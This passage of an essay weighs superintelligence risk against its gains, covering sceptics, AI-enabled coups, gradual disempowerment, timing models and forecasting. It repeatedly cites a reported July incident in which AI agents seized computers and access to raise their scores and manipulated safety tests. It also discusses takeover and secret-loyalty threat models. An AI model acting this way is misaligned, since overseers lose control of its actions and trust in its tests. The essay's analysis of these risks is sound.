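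Pinker also argues that stories such as the "paperclip maximiser", a machine that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He adds that they assume the machine would pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else. He is right that intelligence does not in itself bring a desire for power. But the takeover argument treats power as a means to other goals, and in July agents with no evolved urge to dominate took control of computers because it helped their scores. They sought only a narrow kind of control, so Pinker's objection still partly holds.

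In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) Pinker found it absurd that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be foolish enough to give it power without testing it. He now admits that he underestimated both how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release their products, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reports. The second admission costs him a good deal, because his confidence had rested on the care that engineers normally take. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents seriously, and he recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. In November he again distinguished safety from doom in his follow-up, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

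Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker complaining that believers in the danger pile one dubious assumption on another. Long chains of reasoning deserve suspicion, but five steps that are each 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, still have a 33 per cent chance of all being true. To show that the danger is negligible, Pinker would have to show that at least one step is very unlikely.

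In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that capability turns quickly into power. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to see failures and correct them. They also doubt that machines will greatly surpass people at tasks such as persuasion and forecasting. They would control AI much as engineers control other unreliable systems, by limiting its access, monitoring it and installing fail-safes.

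Their account of adoption fits medicine, where trials and regulators set the pace, but it fits AI research poorly, since Anthropic already gets most of its code from its own models. They also assume that an AI system has only the power that people decide to give it, but the agents in July obtained access that nobody had granted. Still, the incident strengthens the case for their practical advice, because the failure was in the kind of ordinary control that they want developers to take seriously.

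Other sceptics are less specific. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a conversation with Mounk, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, calls existential risk from AI made up and compares it with the chance that hostile aliens will land tomorrow. The comparison is weak because AI systems already exist and some have broken into a company. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes the narrower claim that nobody need worry about extinction by 2030. Even if he is right, the takeover argument could still be sound, because it does not depend on that date.

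### If a few people command the machines

If alignment succeeds in the narrow sense, superintelligent machines will do what their owners want. This removes the danger of a takeover by machines, but the owners could use them to seize power, because obedient machines would not refuse orders. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but an elite unit of the security services would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

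*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone might also build secret loyalties into systems that appear to obey the law, and these loyalties could pass to later generations if the systems helped design their successors. Or a company might keep its best systems for itself and gain a great advantage in strategy, weapons or hacking. Rivals with similar systems could resist, so the danger is greatest if recursive self-improvement lets one group get far ahead.

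Such a regime might last much longer than past dictatorships, which have often ended when the ruler died or his supporters changed sides. It would be less final than extinction but might be just as hard to undo.

Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind this year over the company's contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The case shows how a company can give up a safeguard without pressure from a superintelligence. It also shows an older safeguard at work, since an employee could object and leave.

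Stephen Casper, who is about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, worries more about a few companies having extremely powerful AI than about machines escaping control. According to Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he would therefore like researchers to stop trying to align superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Casper also supports a pause in AI development, and his proposal makes most sense if there is one. Without a pause, reducing alignment research would protect the public from the companies only by making their systems harder for anyone to control.

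Others think the only problem is the owners of AI. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says "The risk isn’t the software" and denies that superintelligence is coming. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames the eccentric way a small group of companies pursues AI. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the public treats the fears of AI companies' employees as expert knowledge, which helps the industry set the terms of the debate.

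These critics share the premise that superintelligence is a myth, which looks weaker after a year in which AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But they don't need that premise to argue that governments and companies can already use AI for mass surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare, and would gain more power if the systems improved. Prospect is also right that building a system does not make someone an authority on the future of humanity. The evidence for the events of July is better than employees' fears, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and outside investigators examined it.

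### If nobody needs people any more

People could also lose control even if every machine obeys its owner and nobody plots a coup. Bill Joy's essay of 2000 quoted a warning that people might drift into dependence on machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why that drift might be hard to stop.

Markets and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms make what ordinary people want because those people have wages to spend. In most rich countries, wages and salaries make up more than half of national income. If machines did nearly all the work, most of that money would go to the machines' owners, and firms would produce mainly for those owners. In time, companies run by AI might trade largely with each other, and people without capital would matter about as little to the economy as people without money do now.

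Governments depend on people in a similar way. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and nurses has reasons to keep its people educated, healthy and fairly content, even if its leaders care nothing for them. Some oil states can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, and have given them little say in government. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used machines for policing might do the same. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained a strong one despite its great oil wealth. This suggests that institutions can survive such a change if they are working well when it comes.

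Culture might drift as well, if machines wrote most of what people read and became the companions they confided in. The three changes would reinforce each other. People who lose economic power usually turn to the state, but companies that pay most of the taxes would have more influence over it than voters who pay little. People who see the danger would have to persuade others through media that machines largely write.

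Each decision to hand work to a machine may look sensible. A firm that keeps people in charge of its purchasing when a machine does the job better will lose customers to a firm that uses the machine, and an army that waits for human approval may lose battles. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and slow adoption would give people time to learn how. But a machine might do that work better too. According to BetaKit, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be so hard for humans to follow that AI will have to review other AI.

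This route has much less direct evidence behind it than the cheating that worries Christiano. People still own the companies and choose many of the governments. Retired people show that a group can do little paid work and still be treated well, partly because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that retired people live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves.

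A better reply is that people could have AIs working for them too. Aligning AI with its owners does nothing to prevent disempowerment, since an AI that faithfully serves a company will help it replace its staff. But if each citizen had a faithful AI, it could warn him about what he was losing and bargain for him with companies and the state. People would have to secure these AIs, and the computing power to run them, while employers and governments still needed human labor.

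## Weighing the gains against the risk

Two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. One may value a very long life more than the other does, or count people the other leaves out. Several writers have expressed these judgments in simple mathematics, which makes it easier to see what would reverse the conclusion.

### One person's gamble

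Suppose a woman can expect to live L0 more years without superintelligence, and L1 more years if someone builds it and all goes well. If it goes badly, she dies at once. If the chance of that is x, building it gives her (1 − x) × L1 years on average. That is more than L0 if x is below 1 − L0/L1.

If she has 40 years left now and would live 1,000 in the good case, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,000, or 96 per cent. She should therefore accept a 95 per cent chance of immediate death if she cares only about her expected number of years. If she instead values the good future at only twice her ordinary remaining life, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/2, or 50 per cent.

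These figures are illustrations. The gap between them depends on whether her five-hundredth year is worth as much to her as the coming year. The exact length of life hardly matters, since raising the good case to 10,000 years would move the first threshold only from 96 to 99.6 per cent.

Most people don't seem to value their years equally. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Someone who valued every year the same would be indifferent to it. Those who refuse may simply be frightened, but they may also have children to bring up and work to finish, which makes the next forty years worth more to them than the forty after that.

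The 96 per cent threshold also depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence did not cure ageing and added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

### When waiting pays

The choice is seldom between now and never. If preparation makes superintelligence safer, people may do better to build it later.

Let p be the risk of catastrophe if developers launch a superintelligence today, so that the chance of success is 1 − p. A year of preparation lowers p and raises the chance of success by the same amount. Meanwhile some people die who would have benefited, and anyone who discounts the future values a later benefit less. Another year of waiting therefore pays as long as

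yearly fall in p ÷ (1 − p) > yearly death rate + yearly discount rate.

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent. If p is 20 per cent and falls by two points a year, the left-hand side is 2/80, or 2.5 per cent, and waiting is better. If p falls by only one point a year, the left-hand side is 1.25 per cent, and launching now is better.

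These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or how fast it falls. But they show that the answer depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If it kept falling by two percentage points a year, waiting would be worthwhile for ten years, until the risk was gone. If it fell by one point a year, developers following the same rule would launch today, with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

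The rule leaves out the value of life before the transition, and including it reverses the result in the second case. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, a thousand years of life is worth about 100 years today, so a launch with a 20 per cent risk is worth about 80. An ordinary year lived while waiting adds 1/80, or 1.25 per cent, to the benefit of delay. That brings the total to 2.5 per cent, which makes waiting better. Launching now would be better only if a year of life afterwards were worth more than about 2.3 ordinary years.

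The rule also leaves out future generations and outcomes that are terrible but not fatal. It treats a 50% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of half the population, though many people would think these very different. It assumes that people would use a delay to prepare, but rivals might use it to catch up.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom works out the timing in much more detail, considering only the interests of people now alive (a person-affecting view). He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a failed launch would kill everyone. A successful one would permanently lower their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching now is better for them than never launching if the chance of failure is below 97 per cent. He compares the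 choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

When he allows for delay, he assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting, include these:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
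|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research is very fast, a long delay is unnecessary because the work is soon done. If it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk falls only a little.

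Some of these results depend heavily on discounting. At 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, distant centuries count for very little, and under his formula the threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97 per cent to about 44. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the threshold rises to about 72 per cent.

He then adds a mild aversion to risk. In that version, if the chance of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and launch when it has fallen to 21 per cent. People who find this unacceptable must reject one of his assumptions, several of which are open to doubt.

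One is the death rate. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant chance of dying of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because in reality most people die old. It makes a short delay look much more costly than it is. His formula for the best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. For a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, this gives eight months. With the actual death rate of 0.8 per cent for m0, it gives nearly eleven years. The right answer is somewhat less, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is far longer than eight months.

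The paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", rests on another doubtful assumption. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing briefly before its full release. He assumes that safety research will go much faster once researchers can study the system itself. In his examples, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, and then much more slowly, so the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

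Researchers would probably learn a lot from the real system, but the figures are guesses, and the advice to hurry at first follows largely from them. His version with safety tests also assumes that a dangerous system fails more often than a safe one. If a system could manipulate the tests, as the agents did in the Hugging Face incident, the results would give false reassurance when the decision depended on them.

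Debating *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with Bostrom on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that counting life-years leaves out much of what ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it worth working out because it could be part of a better view.

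Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. This overstates the case a little, because even someone counting life-years would reject a gamble that is almost certain to fail. But an earlier generation with a one-in-ten chance of success would have taken the gamble, giving no weight to anyone born since.

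A third objection was that failure might be worse than death, for instance if a few people used obedient machines to keep everyone else in servitude. Suppose failure means such a life, and the woman with 40 years left thinks it would be as bad as 1,000 good years would be good. Her threshold then drops from 96 to 48 per cent.

Others pointed to medicine as another route to long life. Bostrom agrees that if anti-ageing treatments arrived without superintelligence, people could wait much longer for it.

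### How much more wealth is worth

Most of the gain in Bostrom's calculation comes from longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk economic growth could justify. He imagines a society that can use AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. When the society stops, it keeps its wealth and the danger ends.

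Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing it is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the society should start. As people grow richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

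How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In that case, the society should run the AI for 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer if they are still alive, but there is about a one in three chance that they are not.

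If the AI is the same but the curvature is somewhat stronger, so that each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the society should stop after four and a half years. By then people are about 57 per cent richer, and the total risk is about 4 per cent.

According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones began with a rough calculation and was surprised by the result. The stronger curvature is common in economics, and it limits how much wealth can improve life. On Jones's figure for the value of life, even unlimited consumption would then make life only 7/6 as good as it is now. The first formula then gives a threshold of 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. The abundance Altman promises would therefore not justify a large risk for people who already live comfortably. It would be worth more to the very poor, but a model with one average person does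 not represent them separately.

In Jones's paper, longer life is the one gain that could make even cautious people accept a large risk, provided death rates fell a lot, because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra goods. Longer life is also central to Bostrom's paper, so the boldest results of both calculations depend on medicine, above all on a cure for ageing.

In Jones's basic model, people also have no reason to wait, because preparation does not reduce the danger. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* in an essay that added the option of a pause. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly settled on a locally best answer instead of the best overall. In the corrected results, a pause was best in some cases where the original results had none.

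### Counting future generations

Humanity goes on when individuals die of old age, so anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival has much less reason to hurry than someone who cares mainly about their own. For humanity, the main danger in waiting is that some other disaster destroys it first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares that danger with the risk from AGI. He was surprised to find that a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity to take, and he noted that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

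At the same 20 per cent risk from superintelligence, and without discounting, the simple rule favours waiting until preparation lowers the risk by less than 0.64 points a year, if only deaths among people now alive count. If only human extinction counts, the threshold is much lower. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 per century, comes to about 0.03 per cent a year. If that were the only other danger, waiting would be worthwhile as long as preparation lowered the risk from superintelligence by about 0.03 points a year, or roughly one point every 37 years.

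Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the best-known case for putting safety before speed. It argues that an enormous number of happy people could live in the reachable universe, and that every year's delay in settling it wastes the energy of countless stars. Extinction would be a far greater loss, however, because the stars will last for billions of years. If a billion years are available, a delay of ten million years loses only 1 per cent of them, while extinction loses them all. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of some ten million years.

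Bostrom could reach such different results in 2003 and 2026 without changing his mind about AI, because the earlier paper gives possible people the same weight as living ones and the later paper gives them none. In 2003 he acknowledged that someone who counts only existing people should reach a modified conclusion, since those people have to live long enough to benefit.

Many people deny that failing to create happy people is a loss. The mathematician Olle Häggström has a different worry in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He distrusts conclusions that come from multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, though he has some sympathy with this way of counting. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but including 10,000 trillion possible future people raises the average to ten billion. He thinks the danger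 to people alive today is a sufficient reason for caution.

People can value future generations less than present ones and still reach a cautious answer. In the LessWrong debate, Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on remote generations. A critic correctly replied that caring less about future people does not mean being indifferent to human extinction. Suppose that humanity would survive without superintelligence, and that its survival matters ten times as much to the woman as her own thousand years would. Her threshold then falls from 96 to about 9 per cent.

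### Who may take the risk

Any of these calculations could be correct without giving anyone the right to act on it. Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who reaches a rising bridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström points out that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may depend on his decisions.

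Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient may choose a dangerous operation for himself but not for his neighbours, and a superintelligence would affect everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the paper's failure to mention consent "shockingly elitist". Bostrom had told his LessWrong critics that one can study the costs and benefits of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not justify a company launching a superintelligence on the basis of the paper.

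Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because any one person could then stop any project that affected the whole world. Häggström concedes that much of the technological progress that made people richer could not have happened under such a rule. He asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but no such elections have taken place.

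People who want to go faster can answer that refusing also imposes a risk. A dying woman who would accept even odds cannot take them if the majority says no. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch and the least time to wait for one. This is the best reply to the consent objection, and a fair vote would have to include such people. But most moral traditions regard killing someone who refused a gamble as worse than failing to save someone who wanted it. The reply also concerns how the public should decide, and it does not entitle a few executives to decide for everyone.

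Consent would have to cover the total risk as well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, given the other dangers AI might remove. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

Opinion surveys cannot replace a vote, but they show how far the public is from having agreed to the risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The wording may have raised the 64 per cent figure, because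 few people will say they want an unsafe machine. That figure also combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who oppose ever building it.

AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a report comparing the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts it had surveyed in 2024. It found that 56 per cent of the experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. That question covers jobs, medicine and much else, so a hopeful answer does not mean that someone would accept a risk of extinction.

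Experts who are hopeful about AI can also worry about it. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. This is unsurprising, since 5 per cent is well below Bostrom's threshold and more than twice Aaronson's.

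None of these surveys included a question about what risk people would accept in return for a much longer life. Häggström guesses that most would find the question absurd and would not accept even a 1 per cent risk. He may be right, but a patient with a year to live might well answer differently. To find out, researchers would have to question people well beyond the United States, where both surveys of the public took place and where only about 4 per cent of the people at risk live.

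## How guiding a change differs from forecasting it

To weigh the gains from superintelligence against its dangers, people need an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers, whose median estimate was 5 per cent, while Alex Turner's estimate is 25 per cent. People cannot use such estimates to decide what to do, because the estimates already include a guess about how people will act.

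### What a forecast averages away

A forecast gives the chance of an outcome averaged over the choices people might make. Someone who wants to guide events needs to know how likely that outcome is if a particular person or group takes a particular action, and how likely it is if they don't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the great powers will sign a treaty limiting the most dangerous AI research. With a treaty, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. Without one, which she thinks 80 per cent likely, she puts it at 36.25 per cent. Her forecast is the average of the two risks, each weighted by how likely it is to apply:

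0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 36.25% = 1% + 29% = 30%.

The 30 per cent is of little use to a diplomat, but the separate estimates with and without a treaty suggest that a treaty would cut the risk by about 31 percentage points. Another forecaster might also say 30 per cent but think a treaty would make no difference. Both would give the same answer in a survey, but only the first would have reason to recommend a treaty to the diplomat as a way to reduce the risk.

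The forecast can also fall without the technology becoming any safer. If the first forecaster comes to think a treaty is 60 per cent likely, her figure drops to 17.5 per cent, though the risk with a treaty and the risk without one are unchanged. Anyone who took the lower figure as evidence that the machines had become safer, and so stopped working for the treaty, would have misread it.

A diplomat can make a treaty more likely but cannot choose it outright. If her work raises its chance from 20 to 22 per cent, and the treaty would itself cut the risk by 31.25 percentage points, she lowers the total risk by 0.625 points. She should compare that reduction with what she could achieve by using her time differently.

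Paul Christiano's "coin flip" was closer to this kind of figure, because he attached a condition about how fast developers build AI.

### Why a conditional forecast may still mislead

The 5 per cent is the risk in futures where governments sign a treaty, and those futures may differ from the others in more than the treaty. Suppose only cautious governments sign, and they would bring the risk down to 5 per cent anyway by inspecting the companies at home. Suppose also that reckless governments never sign, and would ignore a treaty forced on them. Then both of the forecaster's figures would be right, but the treaty would not reduce the risk.

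The same error can also make a treaty seem less effective than it is. Governments might sign only after a terrible accident had shown that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. If the risk in those futures would have been 60 per cent without a treaty, the treaty cuts it by 55 percentage points, far more than one would infer from the forecaster's figures.

In *Causality* (2000), the standard work on the subject, the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses different notation for the two quantities. P(catastrophe | treaty) is the chance of catastrophe if we learn that a treaty exists. P(catastrophe | do(treaty)) is the chance if someone brings a treaty about and changes nothing else beforehand. Medical researchers measure the second kind of quantity by choosing at random who gets a drug, so that the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike, but nobody can assign treaties at random.

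A partial substitute is to ask forecasters to compare the risk in two futures, one in which a parliament ratifies the treaty by one vote and one in which it rejects the treaty by one vote. The governments would be about equally cautious in both, so most of any difference in risk should come from the treaty. The forecasters' answer would still be a judgment, but it would address the diplomat's question.

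### Forecasts that change their own subject

A forecast of human affairs can also alter what it describes. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described a sound bank that was ruined when its depositors believed a rumour that it was insolvent and all tried to withdraw their money. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The prophet can then cite what happened as proof that he was right from the start.

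In the opposite case, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", people respond to a prediction by preventing the predicted event. Suppose AI agents will break into 80 companies next year if nobody publishes a warning, and that for every ten break-ins a forecaster predicts, companies take precautions that prevent six. If she publishes a forecast of 80, they prevent 48 and only 32 happen. She looks like an alarmist, even though there would have been 80 break-ins if she had published nothing.

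She could also have published a correct forecast. If she had published a forecast of 50, companies would have prevented 30 of the 80 break-ins, leaving 50. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast of this kind exists under quite general conditions.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out Simon's version, which needs only a graph. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the result, both running from no companies to all of them. The result can't be fewer than none or more than all, so the line of results starts on or above the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal, and ends on or below it. If small changes in the forecast bring only small changes in the result, the line has no gaps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

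Finding that point is much harder than proving that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe her. If companies take her only half as seriously as she expects, her forecast of 50 break-ins prevents 15 instead of 30, and 65 happen.

If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government will ban the agents if the forecast is more than 50 break-ins, and will otherwise do nothing. Any forecast up to 50 then leads to 80 break-ins, and any higher forecast leads to 10 because of the ban. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think reactions in society are rarely smooth enough for the 1954 results to apply.

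Forecasting only the average result does not always help either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. But Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that for most self-defeating predictions, at least one correct prediction exists.

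For someone who wants to guide events, however, the test of a forecast is its effect, not its accuracy. The correct forecast of 50 break-ins leads to 50, while the mistaken forecast of 80 leads to 32. This gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate, though companies that catch her exaggerating will believe her less the next time. She can avoid the dilemma by saying that there will be 80 break-ins if nobody takes precautions, which stays true however companies respond. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends this kind of conditional wording and also suggests publishing several scenarios side by side.

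It may be hard to tell afterwards whether a warning worked or was never needed. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong when the year changed. Italy and some other countries did much less and also had few failures. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that foreign suppliers had repaired. If the world prepares for a dangerous superintelligence and nothing terrible happens, there will be no unprepared world to compare it with.

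### How a forecast can start a race

Merton also described two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it. AI companies could get into a race in the same way.

Suppose two companies are both close to building superintelligence. Each can take its time over safety or race, and values the results as follows:

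| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

Each company would most like both to be careful, but would rather race than be careful alone. If a company thinks there is a chance q that its rival is racing, being careful is worth 10 × (1 − q) to it on average, and racing is worth 8 × (1 − q) + 4 × q. Racing is therefore better if q is more than one third.

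If a trusted forecaster tells both companies there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is racing, both will be careful. If she says 50 per cent, both will race, and she will seem to have been too optimistic. Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent would each come true. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". He finds that if everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even where no correct private one was possible, because her announcement determines what the group does.

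A mistaken forecast contributed to the nuclear missile build-up of the 1960s. In early 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 long-range missiles by the middle of 1961, but it had only a handful by then. The United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to arm, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962.

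Paying forecasters for accuracy can still reward a forecast that makes a race more likely. Suppose a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of a race would be exactly right, but a forecast of 100 per cent would frighten the companies enough to make a race 95 per cent likely. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, and the lowest score wins. The 50 per cent forecast always misses by half, so it scores 0.25. The 100 per cent forecast is exactly right 95 times in 100 and completely wrong the other five, so it averages 0.05.

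The forecaster would therefore do better by helping to start the race. A forecast of 0 per cent that made a race only 5 per cent likely would score equally well, so she gains as much by starting the race as by preventing it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the outcome it causes.

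Better information prevents a race only if each company would rather be careful when its rival is careful. If racing against a careful rival were worth 12 to them instead of 8, each would do better by racing, whatever it believed about the other. They would then need an agreement with penalties. Which case better describes AI may differ from one pair of rivals to another.

### From spectator to participant

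Many writers on the Singularity have written as spectators, asking when it will come. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. His reasons were that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover later, since anyone who could would already know it. The argument seems especially strong for a superintelligence, whose main product would be new knowledge.

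Popper accepted some predictions about society. He distinguished prophecy, such as predicting that a typhoon is coming, from technological prediction, such as predicting that a shelter will withstand a typhoon only if it is built in a certain way. People can respond to the prophecy only by getting out of the typhoon's way, but they can use the technological prediction to decide what to build. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that Popper also knew predictions could influence events, which he called the "Oedipus effect".

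Ray Kurzweil answers the argument about knowledge by saying that the total can be predictable even if the parts are not, just as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following individual molecules. His curves show computing power per dollar growing exponentially through most of the twentieth century, across five kinds of hardware, two world wars and the Great Depression. This is good evidence that many separate choices can average out into a smooth trend.

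Popper would reply that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. The best-known part of Kurzweil's curve is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. The doubling continued because companies kept hiring more researchers. Charles Jones and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

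Moore's observation also became a target that the chip industry planned around, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Kurzweil's curves are therefore forecasts that already include human choices, such as companies' continued pursuit of faster chips. They cannot show what would happen if companies or governments wanted something else.

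Mark Plus, a member of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for people who believe in the idea of a Singularity. According to the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky later asked Plus for ownership of the word and defined it "to involve activism". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who acts to make a Singularity more likely, not just someone who believes it is possible or probable. Yudkowsky classed the Singularity as a natural event, meaning one that happens because people make it happen, rather than as destiny, which comes whatever people do.

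The same attitude shaped the movement's practical work. Its mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, opened in March 1999, and a notice for the list restricted discussion to "specific efforts and immediate choices" and ruled out futuristic debate. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* treated 2010 as a target to work towards and added that 2005 would be better, whereas Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a forecast.

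Becoming a participant did not make Yudkowsky good at steering. He tried to make the Singularity more likely and largely assumed it would be good, because he had once been sure that a superintelligence would also be highly ethical. He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the Singularity, but within eight months he began to worry that intelligence would not bring benevolence. The institute is now MIRI, which opposes building superintelligence with present methods. A participant has to ask how an action changes the chance of a good outcome, which can be very different from the chance of a Singularity.

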